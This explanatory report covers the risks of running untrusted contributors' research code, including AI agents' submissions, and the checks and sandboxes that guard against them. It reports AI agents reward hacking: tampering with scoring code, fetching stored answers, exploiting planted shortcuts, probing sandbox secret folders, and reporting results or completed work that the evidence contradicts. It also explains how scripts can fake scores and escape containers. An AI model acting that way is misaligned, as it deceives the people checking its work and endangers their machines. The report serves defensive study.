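# Running research code from untrusted contributors: threats, checks and defences

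## What can go wrong when a project runs a stranger's code

Many research projects accept work from strangers. Volunteers send changes to open-source software, contestants send entries to machine-learning competitions, and AI agents now send both. To judge a contribution, the project usually has to run the stranger's code on its own computers. It also wants to rely on what the stranger claims about the code, such as "this trains a better model".

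A small example shows most of what can go wrong. A project trains a language model and publishes its training code, the program that feeds text to the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. An outsider edits the script and reports that the edit lowers the model's validation loss (its error on text kept out of training) from 1.120 to 1.105. The outsider sends the edit as a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code made on a code-hosting site such as GitHub. The outsider is the contributor, and the script and the claim together are the submission. The host is the project that receives the submission, along with the machines on which the project runs it. To check the claim, the host uses a verifier, which here is a program that trains the model with the new script and measures the loss again. The contributor can also be an AI agent. In autoresearch,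 a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Fortune (2026) described, an agent makes such edits by itself.

The loss in the example has an exact definition. If the test text has $N$ bytes and the model reads it as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the loss in bits per byte is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Lower is better. At a loss of 1.1, the model could compress a million bytes of unseen text to about 138,000.

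In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran a public contest, Parameter Golf, that was almost identical to this example. Contestants competed for the lowest loss on a fixed collection of web text. The model and code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and the model had to train within ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents.

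### Five harms

The most obvious harm is an attack on the host's machines. A contributor's training script has all the permissions of the account that runs it, so besides training the model, it could delete files or leave behind a program that keeps running after the job ends and tries to access other machines on the network. GitHub warns, in documentation quoted in the forum thread *Self-hosted runner security with public repositories*, that anyone can copy a public project and that a pull request from the copy may run dangerous code on a build machine the project operates.

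A script can also steal from the machines it runs on without damaging them. A secret is a password, token or key that gives access to other systems, and a training machine often stores several, for instance to download data or upload logs. Y-Security's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* notes that build machines run by a project may hold credentials and internal data while executing arbitrary code by design. In the example, a script could also steal the held-out data, the test text that the contributor is not supposed to see. If the script reads this text during the host's rerun, it can send it out, or store parts of it in the model so that the model "predicts" text the script has already read.

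A contributor can make a false claim, meaning report a result that the submission did not achieve, without breaking into anything. They may never have measured the 1.105, or they may have got it by luck. Training results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. If that variation follows a bell curve, someone who runs the *unchanged* script twenty times and reports the best run will, on average, beat the true mean by almost 1.9 standard deviations. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a community contest in efficient training, results must clear a statistical noise floor to prevent such "seed hacking", according to Prime Intellect, a company that set AI agents to work on the contest.

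Some entries to OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest claimed losses too low for luck to explain. On 27 March 2026 the contest's list of pull requests included one with a loss of 0.00000035, when ordinary entries stood near 1.1. By the definition above, a model with that loss would have a 78% chance of reproducing a million bytes of unseen web text without an error. An organiser at OpenAI disallowed a different entry, with a loss of about 0.10, because its method looked ahead to the correct token while mixing its probabilities and did not rescale them correctly. The formula measures prediction only if the model fixes its probabilities before it has access to the correct token, and only if they sum to one over all possible next tokens. Code that breaks either condition can push the loss towards zero without improving the model. *Record* (2026), another pull request, reduced its loss from 1.1264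 to 0.8186 by adapting the model to each test document over several passes and counting only the score from the last one. The organiser called this "equivalent to training on test" and closed the pull request.

AI agents make false claims about larger pieces of research too. *Into the Unknown* (2026) graded 135 research submissions, from nine agents working on 15 papers each. In 85 submissions the agent reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, in 68 it claimed to have completed work that it had not, and in 90 the paper did not match its own code. A host can find that mismatch only by reading both the paper and the code.

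Even if the script does reach 1.105 and the host's rerun confirms it, the same edit may carry a flaw that the loss does not measure. The flaw could be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that its author can trigger and that ordinary tests do not reveal. For example, the trained model might respond in a special way to a phrase that only the contributor knows. Or it could be an honest mistake, such as a setting that helps the small model and ruins a larger one. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) lists subtle supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they depend on) and performance regressions among the burdens on open-source maintainers. A hidden flaw does its damage after the host has adopted the change and other people have built on it.

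The last harm is that a host can receive more submissions than it can check. Parameter Golf's rules allow each training run up to ten minutes on an eight-processor machine, so a host with one such machine could rerun at most 144 full-length submissions a day, or 48 if it ran each with three seeds. At its busiest, the contest received hundreds a day. OpenAI reproduced the entries on its record leaderboard, but it could not inspect every submission by hand, so it built an AI triage bot to pick out those that needed human review. It also saw that one rule-breaking submission could lead to more, because agents copied one another's ideas when these scored unusually well.

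Projects run out of human attention before they run out of computing time. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) studies how open-source projects govern AI-generated contributions. It quotes the maintainers of FastAPI, a web framework, who call low-effort AI submissions "a Denial-of-service attack on our human effort". The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, investigate security reports before other work, and complain that invented reports keep them from working on the project. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) describes a bug-bounty programme that had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Its maintainer blamed the programme's decline on AI-generated reports and poorer reports from humans.

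Limiting each account to a few submissions a day does little if accounts are free, because one party can open a hundred of them. Security researchers call this use of fake identities a Sybil attack. Fake identities also corrupt any check that relies on votes. Suppose the host accepts a result once two out of three randomly chosen accounts have confirmed it. A party that controls a share $f$ of the accounts wins such a vote on its own with probability $3f^2 - 2f^3$. With 10 accounts out of 100, that is about 3%; after the party opens 400 more, it is about 91%. A party with many accounts can also collect enough scores to tune its entry to the held-out test data, since each score reveals a little about that data.

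### Safe to run, and true

Hosts have to ask whether each submission is safe to run and whether its claim is true. These are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because a single successful run seems to answer both.

The entry that looked ahead to the correct token had a worthless score, but no one reported that it harmed the machine that ran it. A script could also harm the host while producing a correct score. For example, it could lower the loss to 1.105 as the contributor promised, but copy the host's access token to another computer while the verifier confirms the result.

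Tools that guard against hostile code often do not check for false results, and vice versa. Charmhub's *github-runner docs* describe a system that runs each build machine as a single-use virtual machine, which limits what a hostile job can leave behind but does not stop the job from reporting a false loss figure. Organisers of BOSC, an open-source bioinformatics conference, used an AI-driven tool that builds submitted software in a disposable container, an isolated environment that is deleted afterwards. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (2026) explains that the tool records a success if the build completes and the project either passes its tests or has none. This is a sensible way to learn whether other people can install the software, but it gives no reason to believe its authors' scientific claims.

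The checks for correctness and safety can interfere with each other. If the submitted script can write to the file where the verifier stores the score, the host can't trust the score. So a host needs some isolation even if it has nothing worth stealing and cares only about correct results. Code that passes both checks can still contain a hidden flaw. "Safe to run" normally means safe inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach, but the code runs outside the sandbox once the host adopts the change.

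### Attackers, careless people and agents chasing a score

Some contributors are malicious and want the token or a leaderboard place they did not earn. Others make mistakes or misjudge an unclear rule. Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes Parameter Golf from a contestant's point of view. On 27 March the organisers retroactively banned a caching technique, which put an entry that had scored below 1.0 at risk. Maio published an article celebrating that entry the same day.

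AI agents fit neither description well, because they can do what an attacker does without any intent to harm the host. This happens in reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an early account of it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 tampered with scoring code or fetched the stored answer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan respected the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR knew of only one comparable case among its human testers, who had a financial incentive to score well, but noted that humans have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

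Newer models still do this. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents small prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same entity (a user or device, say) appeared in both the training and test sets, so an agent could look up much of the answer instead of predicting it. AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and the agents had often named or questioned the shortcut before submitting. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The setting seems to matter, though. In a few preliminary runs with autoresearch, Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating, which they attributed to its stricter procedure and clearer instructions.

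The overlap with ordinary attacks is clearest in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). Nine models worked on 20 programming tasks from large open-source projects, in a sandbox with no network access and no copy of the published solutions. Nearly every model searched for a solution anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. Some probed the sandbox itself, including the folder where it keeps secrets. Claude Opus 4.8 did not. Gui's most serious category includes some searches through installed software that an honest engineer might also make, so the exact extent of the cheating is debatable. This hardly matters to a host, because a program searching for an answer can open the same folders as one searching for passwords, and on a badly isolated machine both will find whatever those folders contain.

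The host's defences must be largely the same for all of these contributors, because the host sees the submission but has little evidence of the motive. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on software supply chains observed that the most effective way to write a malicious change is to reuse published examples of known programming weaknesses, because the author can then pass it off as a common mistake. A defence that depends on telling saboteurs from beginners fails against such a change, whereas blocking network access stops a stolen token from leaving the machine, whoever or whatever tried to send it.

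Motive affects which additional measures are worthwhile. Clear rules help people who want to follow them, and penalties work on those who have something to lose. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* describes a scheme in which contributors put down a deposit and forfeit it to any challenger who finds a defect. Neither measure does much about an agent that ignores the rules and whose owner never looked at the submission. A deliberate attacker will study the defences and try again, so a host that wants a single set of defences has to design it with attackers in mind.

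### What the host has to trust

No host can check everything, and each of its defences relies on something else working. The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security promise to hold. "Trusted" means only that the host depends on these parts. They can still be full of bugs, and those bugs are the usual reason the promise fails.

What the trusted base includes depends on the promise being made. If the promise is that a script cannot steal the project's access token, the trusted base includes the sandbox software and the settings that determine which secrets the machine holds. If the promise is that the script reaches 1.105, it includes the evaluation program and the secrecy of the test text. In the disallowed Parameter Golf entry, the contributor's own code produced the probabilities used to compute the loss, so the host was trusting the code it meant to test.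 The usual fix is to shrink the trusted base, for example by moving the scoring into a separate program that the submission cannot alter, and then to examine what remains carefully.

How far a host can reduce what it must trust depends mostly on what the contributor sends. A short program can check some mathematical answers completely, but no program can certify that a large change to a codebase contains nothing unwelcome. It therefore makes sense to choose and compare cases by what the contributor sends and what the host must trust to accept it.

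| What the contributor sends | What the host must trust |
|---|---|
| Training code with a claimed improvement | The sandbox, the evaluation program and the held-out data |
| A mathematical answer or proof | The checking program and the exact statement of the problem |
| A kernel (a small, fast program for a graphics processor) | The timer and the comparison with a correct result |
| A pull request that starts an automatic build | The build settings and the permissions of the build machine |
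| A dataset | The software that opens it |
| Code for the project to adopt | The tests and the reviewers |
| Results computed on the contributor's own machine | The method for rechecking or comparing work done out of sight |

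## Shared automated research: checking a claimed improvement by running it again

Autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent edits training code by itself, is one of the easiest cases for a host that wants to check strangers' code. Only three files matter in Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026). One prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent must not change it. Another, `train.py`, contains the model and the whole training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions for the agent, written by a person in plain English. The agent edits `train.py`, trains for five minutes on one GPU and checks the validation loss in bits per byte. If the loss fell, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it discards the edit and tries another. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

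Karpathy wants to let strangers' agents search for improvements too. In *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, a No Priors podcast interview published on 20 March 2026, he described a large pool of untrusted workers on the internet who submit commits (recorded changes to the code) and a pool of trusted workers who verify them. Commits build on one another, a little like the blocks of a blockchain, and the only reward is a place on a leaderboard.

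The scheme depends on an improvement taking much more computation to find than to check. A contributor may have to try 10,000 ideas to find one that lowers the loss, but the host only has to run that one. Karpathy compares this to Folding@home, where volunteers' computers look for low-energy shapes of a protein. Such shapes are hard to find, but anyone can calculate the energy of a shape that someone else has found.

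A real search can take far more compute than checking its result. Prime Intellect's agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours to cut the number of training steps in the nanoGPT speedrun from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. That is an average of about 1.4 GPU-hours per run. If the winning run was of average length, a host could repeat it ten times with about a thousandth of the compute used in the search.

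Karpathy also warned that running arbitrary code that anyone can send you is "very sketchy and dodgy". The freedom to write any code makes the method both powerful and dangerous. Older automated searches chose from a menu of options, and Karpathy, in remarks quoted by Fortune, called one of them useless compared with a language model "writing arbitrary code". A menu is much safer to open to strangers, because the host could accept a few numbers, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment), and put them into its own script without running any of the contributor's code, although this would miss every idea that needs new code.

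### What autoresearch@home takes on trust

A project called autoresearch@home had already opened the loop to other people's agents on 11 March. According to its launch announcement, *Autoresearch_at_home* (austinbaggio, 2026), an agent reads the current best result, edits `train.py`, runs the experiment on its owner's GPU and publishes the outcome. If the reported loss beats the best so far, the edit becomes the new baseline for every other agent. The project also asks participants to verify by email that they are real people.

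The announcement's only check is the email check, which is weak because one person can have many addresses. The announcement doesn't mention the organisers rerunning anything before a new baseline takes effect, so the project takes the reported loss on trust. In the discussion that followed (*Autoresearch@home*, 2026), austinbaggio argued that this matters little because anyone can reproduce a score from the published source code, and that the hard part of verification is "already solved" because the metrics are "deterministic". One reader tried to look at the code behind some results, but the links led to missing pages. Another commenter replied that the agents share their whole solutions.

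Even with the code, the score is less reproducible than austinbaggio suggested. Training stops after five minutes of wall-clock time, and a faster GPU does more training in that time. Karpathy accepts the drawback that results from different computing platforms are not comparable. In autoresearch@home, one participant might rent a data-centre GPU while another uses an old gaming PC, as one of austinbaggio's teammates did. Someone could therefore set a record by running an unchanged script on better hardware, and an honest check on a slower machine would fail to confirm a real improvement. A host avoids both errors by running the baseline and the submission on the same type of machine.

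*630‑Line Autoresearch*, a summary of the project on the blog Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports that the project grew to more than 80 agents in four days and that some of them began verifying results without being assigned to. Their checks are useful, but the host has no more reason to trust a volunteer verifier than the agent it checks, and the verdict may come after other agents have built on the result.

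Participants in autoresearch@home are also hosts. The current best script comes from a stranger, and every agent that builds on it runs it on its owner's computer. Karpathy's instructions for the original, single-user system suggest starting the agent with its permission checks switched off. A person can reasonably take that risk with their own agent and their own code. When the code comes from outside, a made-up low loss could be enough to get a harmful script onto many machines. To prevent this, someone has to rerun each record in an isolated environment before it becomes the baseline.

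Other projects keep the checking to themselves. researchcloud's *Multiplayer autoresearch* invites agents from anywhere, but keeps the results log and the verification on its own servers and signs every verified result. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, takes a middle course in *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a challenge to reproduce conference papers. Where feasible, contributors must run at least one larger experiment per claim on the company's computing service and record the job's address, command and result. A reader can then look up the job instead of relying on the contributor's word that it ran.

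### How much of an improvement is luck

A host that reruns each submission still has to decide what counts as confirmation, because the loss varies with the random seed. One autoresearch@home agent measured this variation by running 100 experiments that differed only in the seed. According to the blog's summary, the scores varied by about 0.002 bits per byte, so many reported gains may be noise.

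If 0.002 is the standard deviation and the variation follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 changes that have no effect will, by luck, look about 3.9 standard deviations better than the baseline, or almost 0.008 bits per byte. The best of 2,300 such changes, roughly the number of experiments autoresearch@home ran in its first four days, will look about 3.5 standard deviations better, or 0.007. According to the summary, one of the project's findings, a smaller batch size with twice as many training steps, gave a gain of 0.007. This gain may well be real, since more steps are a plausible reason for a lower loss, but its size alone doesn't prove it.

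Keeping every change that beats the best score so far also lets some luck through. If no change has any effect, the $k$-th run has a $1/k$ chance of being the best yet, so a baseline run followed by 100 useless changes will lead the agent to keep

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{101}\approx 4.2$$

of them on average. This is a useful yardstick for autoresearch itself. In a two-day run that the same summary describes, Karpathy's agent made 276 experiments and found 29 improvements. Luck alone would have produced about five, so the agent must have found something real, although the count can't tell anyone which of the 29 to keep.

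The host can do better by rerunning submissions and comparing them with a baseline averaged over enough seeds to make its error negligible. Suppose the host reruns 1,000 useless changes once each and accepts those that beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations. Each has a 2.3% chance of passing, so about 23 pass. If the host had measured the baseline only once, random error in the baseline would raise that number to about 79.

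Averaging four reruns halves the standard deviation of the result. The bar stays where it was, but it is now four standard deviations of the average away, and the expected number of useless changes that pass falls from 23 to 0.03. The same averaging makes the test more reliable for changes that are clearly better than the bar, and stricter for changes below it:

| True gain, in standard deviations of one run | Passes on one rerun | Passes on the average of four |
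|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 84% | 98% |

A host that also wants to catch small gains has to lower the bar and pay for more reruns. For a true gain of $\delta$ standard deviations, suppose the host wants the bar to lie four standard errors above zero (so that luck almost never passes) and two below the true gain (so that the real thing almost always does). The standard error of an average of $n$ runs is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\delta = 6/\sqrt{n}$ and

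$$n = \frac{36}{\delta^2}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, confirming a gain of 0.006 takes four runs. Confirming a gain of 0.001 takes 144 runs, or twelve GPU-hours. The edit from 1.120 to 1.105 in the opening example would be a gain of 7.5 standard deviations, so a single rerun would be enough to check it. But projects tend to find the big gains first, and checking takes more compute as the remaining gains shrink, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

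The host can avoid many of these runs by running every submission once and giving four fresh runs only to those that pass. For the 1,000 useless changes, this takes about 1,092 runs instead of 4,000, but it loses some good submissions that scored badly by chance the first time. Designers of automated research systems have begun to build in something similar. *A Deterministic Testbed for Self-Organizing Agent-Team Coordination* (2026) reimplements the mechanisms of AutoScientists, a system of cooperating agents, including one that confirms that a claimed improvement lies outside the range of noise.

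### What more reruns cannot fix

Fresh seeds do nothing about errors that are the same in every run. The validation text is a sample, and a change can suit that sample better than it suits language in general. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of this error across changes and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation from the seed. The average of $n$ reruns then has variance

$$\sigma_v^2 + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n},$$

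and however large $n$ becomes, $\sigma_v^2$ remains. The error may be small, because the host scores the baseline on the same text and much of the peculiarity cancels out. But thousands of agents searching against one text will find whatever is there. If $\sigma_v$ were 0.0005, the best of 10,000 useless changes would look 0.0019 better on that text, and it would look 0.0019 better again each time the host reran it.

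This is overfitting to a reused validation set, and it can happen without anyone cheating. The host can detect it by scoring the few changes that survive the reruns on held-out text that no contributor's agent has ever received a score on, because a lucky fit to the old text will not carry over. The held-out text also becomes less reliable with use, since each reported score helps select the next round of changes. The host should therefore use it rarely, report only whether a submission passed, and replace it from time to time. A language-modelling project can collect text that appeared after the submission arrived, but a project with a small medical dataset may have no replacement available.

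A change can also bring a real gain in a five-minute training run and be worthless in a longer one. When the blog The New Guard tried autoresearch on an RTX 5090 graphics card, every structural change that added computation did worse, because it left time for fewer training steps. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing reports that the agents in autoresearch@home found the same, with a model of 16 layers instead of 12 completing 23% fewer steps and scoring worse. These results show what works best in five minutes, which may not be what works best in a month of training.

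Karpathy is interested in whether improvements in small models carry over to large ones. In the interview with No Priors, he described how researchers explore with small models and then try to extrapolate. A rerun at the original size gives no evidence of whether an improvement carries over, so the host has to test at larger sizes. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, needs about a hundred times the computation, so a five-minute run would take more than eight hours. A thousand such checks would keep one GPU busy for most of a year, so in practice a host would reserve them for the few changes it means to adopt.

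Checking takes the most compute when the contributor's claim is about the search itself. The interviewer, Sarah Guo, suggested a contest to write the best instructions for the agent, and Karpathy liked the idea. To check an entry, the host would have to repeat a whole night of about 100 experiments several times, because results vary by chance from night to night. Prime Intellect faced this problem when it compared 18 AI models as researchers. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 separate searches, with several seeds per model. The longest ran for eight days on eight GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours for a single data point. Karpathy's argument does not apply here, because checking takes as much compute as searching.

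### Keeping the score out of the contributor's reach

The host's reruns so far have at least produced genuine numbers, but a host using autoresearch as it stands could not count on that. programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, shows that running `train.py` prints both the validation loss and the number of seconds spent training. The contributor edits this file, so a script that trains nothing could print any loss, and a host that read the printed line would "confirm" it.

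The agent must not change the file that contains the evaluation function, but this rule gives little protection if the submitted script calls that function. A Python program can replace functions it has loaded, so the script can change the evaluation without editing the file. The host has to do the scoring in a separate program that starts after training has ended and reads held-out text that the training script could never access. The host must also time the run itself and stop the script from outside when the allotted time is up.

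The separation can't be complete, because contributors may redesign the model, and the scoring program needs probabilities from their model code to compute the loss. The program can confine that code to a separate process, pass it the text so far, rescale the probabilities it returns so that they sum to one, and only then move on to the next token. This enforces both conditions that rule-breaking entries to Parameter Golf violated, but scoring token by token is slow. A faster test is to change the later part of a text and check whether the model's earlier predictions change, which they shouldn't if the model has no access to later text. This test can miss a model that looks ahead only on some texts, so a careful host would still score record entries token by token.

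If the host reruns a script with the contributor's lucky random seed on the same kind of machine, it may reproduce the luck. The host should choose new seeds after the submission arrives. The script could ignore them, so it's safer to vary something the script doesn't control, such as the order in which the host supplies the training text.

In an older design, the host never runs a contributor's code. *Trustless parallel local search for effective distributed algorithm discovery* (Besarabov and Kolev, 2020) proposed a network called ScyNet, where contributors keep their programs and send only the answers. For each round of tests, the network picks several participants at random as "challengers". Each challenger publishes fresh test questions along with the encrypted answers. The contributors run their programs on the questions and submit encrypted outputs, so that no one can copy a rival.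 After the deadline, everyone reveals their keys, and each program receives its median score across all the challengers' tests. A challenger might supply wrong answers or leak the right ones to a friend, but the median tolerates this as long as fewer than half of the challengers do it.

Collecting only outputs, not code, removes the risk of hostile code, and the fresh questions deal with overfitting to a fixed test. This would not work for autoresearch, because the host can't tell from the outputs how the contributor produced them. Someone could train for a week on a hundred GPUs and present the result as five minutes' work. The design suits a host that wants good predictions, however they were produced, but a host that wants a better training script has to run the script.

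### Floods, deposits and audits

The claim that checking takes less compute than searching assumes that the contributor searched, but an attacker can invent results instead. A language model can make up 1,000 edits and their losses in a few minutes, while the host needs 83 GPU-hours to rerun all 1,000 edits for five minutes each. False claims therefore take more compute to check than to make, and submitting many of them is itself an attack on the host.

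The burden of 83 GPU-hours depends on the host. In the launch discussion, austinbaggio mentioned renting a GPU for a day "for the price of lunch", so rerunning the flood of 1,000 edits would cost about three and a half times that. But if the host has only one GPU, the flood also delays every honest contributor by three and a half days, and an attacker can send 100,000 edits as easily as 1,000. Honest traffic can also be heavy. An example record in the documentation of Hyperspace AI, which runs a similar network, lists 660 agents and 27,247 experiments. Rerunning every experiment for five minutes would take about 2,270 GPU-hours.

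A host can reduce the cost of reruns by stopping any that are far behind the baseline after a minute, although it will lose some changes that start slowly but finish well. It can also charge for entry. In ScyNet, contributors pay a fee for each submission and lock up a stake, and only those with the highest stakes enter each round. The fees go to the best performers, the challengers and the people who run the network. If the fee equals the cost of a rerun, an attacker who floods the host with submissions covers the cost of checking them, no matter how many accounts they use, but the fee also deters a student who has a good idea and can't afford to submit it.

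Another way to save is to audit only some submissions, and to make a failed audit hurt. Say that the host reruns each submission with probability $p$. A contributor puts down a deposit $D$ and forfeits it if the rerun exposes a false claim. A false claim that escapes the audit brings a gain $G$, such as prize money. The cheat wins $G$ with probability $1-p$ and loses $D$ with probability $p$, so cheating loses money on average when

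$$pD > (1-p)\,G.$$

If the host audits half of all submissions, the deposit has to exceed the gain. If it audits one in ten, the deposit must be more than nine times the gain, and if it audits one in a hundred, more than 99 times. For 1,000 submissions, auditing one in ten takes about eight GPU-hours, compared with 83 for auditing them all.

The formula holds only if an audit finds every fault. If it finds a fault only with probability $q$, the host has to replace $p$ with $pq$. If the host audits one submission in ten and $q = 0.5$, the necessary deposit rises from 9 to 19 times the gain. Noise can also make an honest contributor fail an audit. According to the table above, a contributor with a true improvement of three standard deviations fails a single rerun 16% of the time. With one submission in ten audited, that contributor would lose a deposit of nine times the gain about once in 60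 submissions, and would probably not come back. So the host should reject a result that merely falls short of the bar but return the deposit, and should keep the deposit only when the discrepancy is too large to be due to chance.

The host also has to know $G$. It knows the prize, but a place on the leaderboard might be worth nothing to one contributor and might lead to a job offer for another. The host should rerun every claimed record and a random sample of the other claims, because one false record that becomes everyone's baseline does more damage than fifty false claims in the middle of the leaderboard.

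The deposit scheme from the previous section leaves the auditing of open-source contributions to other people. In *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), a maintainer publishes a description of the change they want and a test suite, and a contributor submits the code and a bond. For a set period, anyone may rebuild the code, look for hidden behaviour or regressions, and challenge the submission. A panel decides the dispute, and others can challenge its ruling. If the challenger was right, they receive a reward and the contributor loses the bond. If no challenge succeeds, the maintainer merges the code and the contributor gets the bond back.

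Shi and Joo set the size of the bond by the rule

$$B > \frac{F}{P_e},$$

where $F$ is what it costs to mount a challenge and $P_e$ is the estimated probability that the submission contains an error. The rule makes challenging profitable, since a challenger expects to win $P_e B$ and spends $F$. They conclude that honesty is then the only rational choice.

This doesn't follow, because the rule leaves out the cheat's gain. Suppose a rerun costs 50 cents and one submission in ten is false. The rule then requires a bond of just over $5. If a false record is worth $500 to the contributor, cheating pays unless challengers catch it more than 99% of the time. Shi and Joo also use $P_e$ for a different quantity, the probability that someone challenges a wrong result. Their argument that cheating is irrational relies on treating the two quantities as the same.

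It is also doubtful that challengers will turn up. If the bonds work and nearly everyone is honest, a challenger who pays for reruns finds almost nothing and soon stops, which makes cheating safe again. If challengers care only about profit and receive the whole bond, cheating and checking balance when the expected payout from a check equals its cost, which happens when a share $F/B$ of submissions is false. A bond of ten times the cost of a check would therefore leave one submission in ten false. Shi and Joo partly recognise this problem and suggest paying challengers to investigate work that attracts little attention, even when the challengers expect no profit. That amounts to auditing at the host's expense, which is more dependable than relying on bonds if the project can afford it.

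Finally, Shi and Joo assume that someone can find and demonstrate any error at a finite cost. A few reruns can expose a falsely reported loss, but finding and demonstrating a backdoor could cost more than any deposit a contributor would agree to post. A deposit also does not protect the machine that runs the audit, because a contributor who wants the host's access token can steal it during the audit and may be willing to lose the deposit.

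## Sandboxes: what containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines each keep out

Every rerun and audit starts by running a stranger's code, so the host needs a sandbox before checking anything. Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines are the usual choices on Linux, and they differ mainly in how much of the host's operating system the code can reach.

### What happens when a program opens a file

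A program can do arithmetic and change its own memory by itself. For almost anything else, such as opening a file or sending data over a network, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. For example, to open a data file, a training script puts the number that means "open a file" and the file's name where the kernel expects them, then executes a special processor instruction. The processor pauses the script and runs the kernel's code with the kernel's powers. The kernel checks whether the script's account may read the file and, if so, opens it and returns a number that the script can use to refer to it. The processor then gives up the extra powers and resumes the script.

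The permission check works only if the kernel's code is sound. Linux has more than 400 system calls, written mostly in C, a language in which a small mistake can let a program overwrite memory it should not reach. A script that triggers such a mistake can gain the kernel's powers, and then no permission check applies to it. gVisor's *Security Model* cites Dirty Cow, a timing flaw in Linux that let an ordinary program take control of memory belonging to the system.

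In a container, the host's own kernel gives the script a private set of files, processes and network connections, limits its memory and processor time, and can refuse some system calls. But the same kernel still handles the calls it allows, so the gVisor project describes a program in this position as "one system call away from host compromise". Docker, the best-known container software, allows 361 system calls unconditionally by default. A shorter list would be safer, but whoever writes it would have to know which calls each program needs, and they can't know this for code that strangers have yet to write.

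gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program in "user space", without a kernel's powers, and re-implements much of Linux in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. When the script makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry answers. If the script asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and the host's kernel does nothing. When the Sentry needs something from the host, it makes a call of its own from a short permitted list. An attacker therefore has to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel, and the two share no code.

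A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, which handles the script's system calls. When the guest tries to do something that needs the host, the processor interrupts it and a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor takes over. The monitor imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. A script that takes control of the guest kernel still has to find a flaw in the monitor or in the host's virtualisation code to get out of the virtual machine. Firecracker is a monitor for microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to a few devices and a small kernel. Amazon uses it for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*).

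Containers add the least overhead of these designs. They start quickly, run at nearly full speed and support almost any Linux program. A virtual machine has to start its own kernel and reserve memory, and it may keep a second copy of data that the host has already loaded. gVisor starts like an ordinary program and takes memory only as needed, but intercepting system calls takes time. Google Cloud's documentation for *GKE Sandbox*, a service built on gVisor, warns that programs making many small reads and writes may need more powerful machines. A training script that opens a million small image files would slow down noticeably, while one that loads a few large files and then computes for five minutes would hardly slow down. gVisor also supports only the kernel features that its developers have rewritten. Programs that rely on `io_uring`, a fast way to read and write files, get an error.

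### Five products on one server

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. They installed all five on one rented server with default settings, measured what the code inside could reach and learn, and studied each product's record of flaws, fixes and testing. They assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, and they did not try to escape from any of the sandboxes.

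| Product and design | Kinds of system call made to the host | Risky kernel features in reach, of 14 | Leaks, of 28 tests | Published flaws in 24 months (escapes) | Version of the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| daytona: container (runc) | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
| gVisor: user-space kernel | 41 | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| microsandbox: microVM (libkrun) | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Updated every 1–3 months |
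| e2b, self-hosted: microVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| arrakis: microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |

The engine, named in brackets, is the software that isolates the code, and the product is the package around it. For the first measurement, Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a small data-analysis script 100 times and counted the different system calls that reached the host's kernel. The counts closely match the differences in design, ranging from 62 for the container down to 8–25 for the microVMs.

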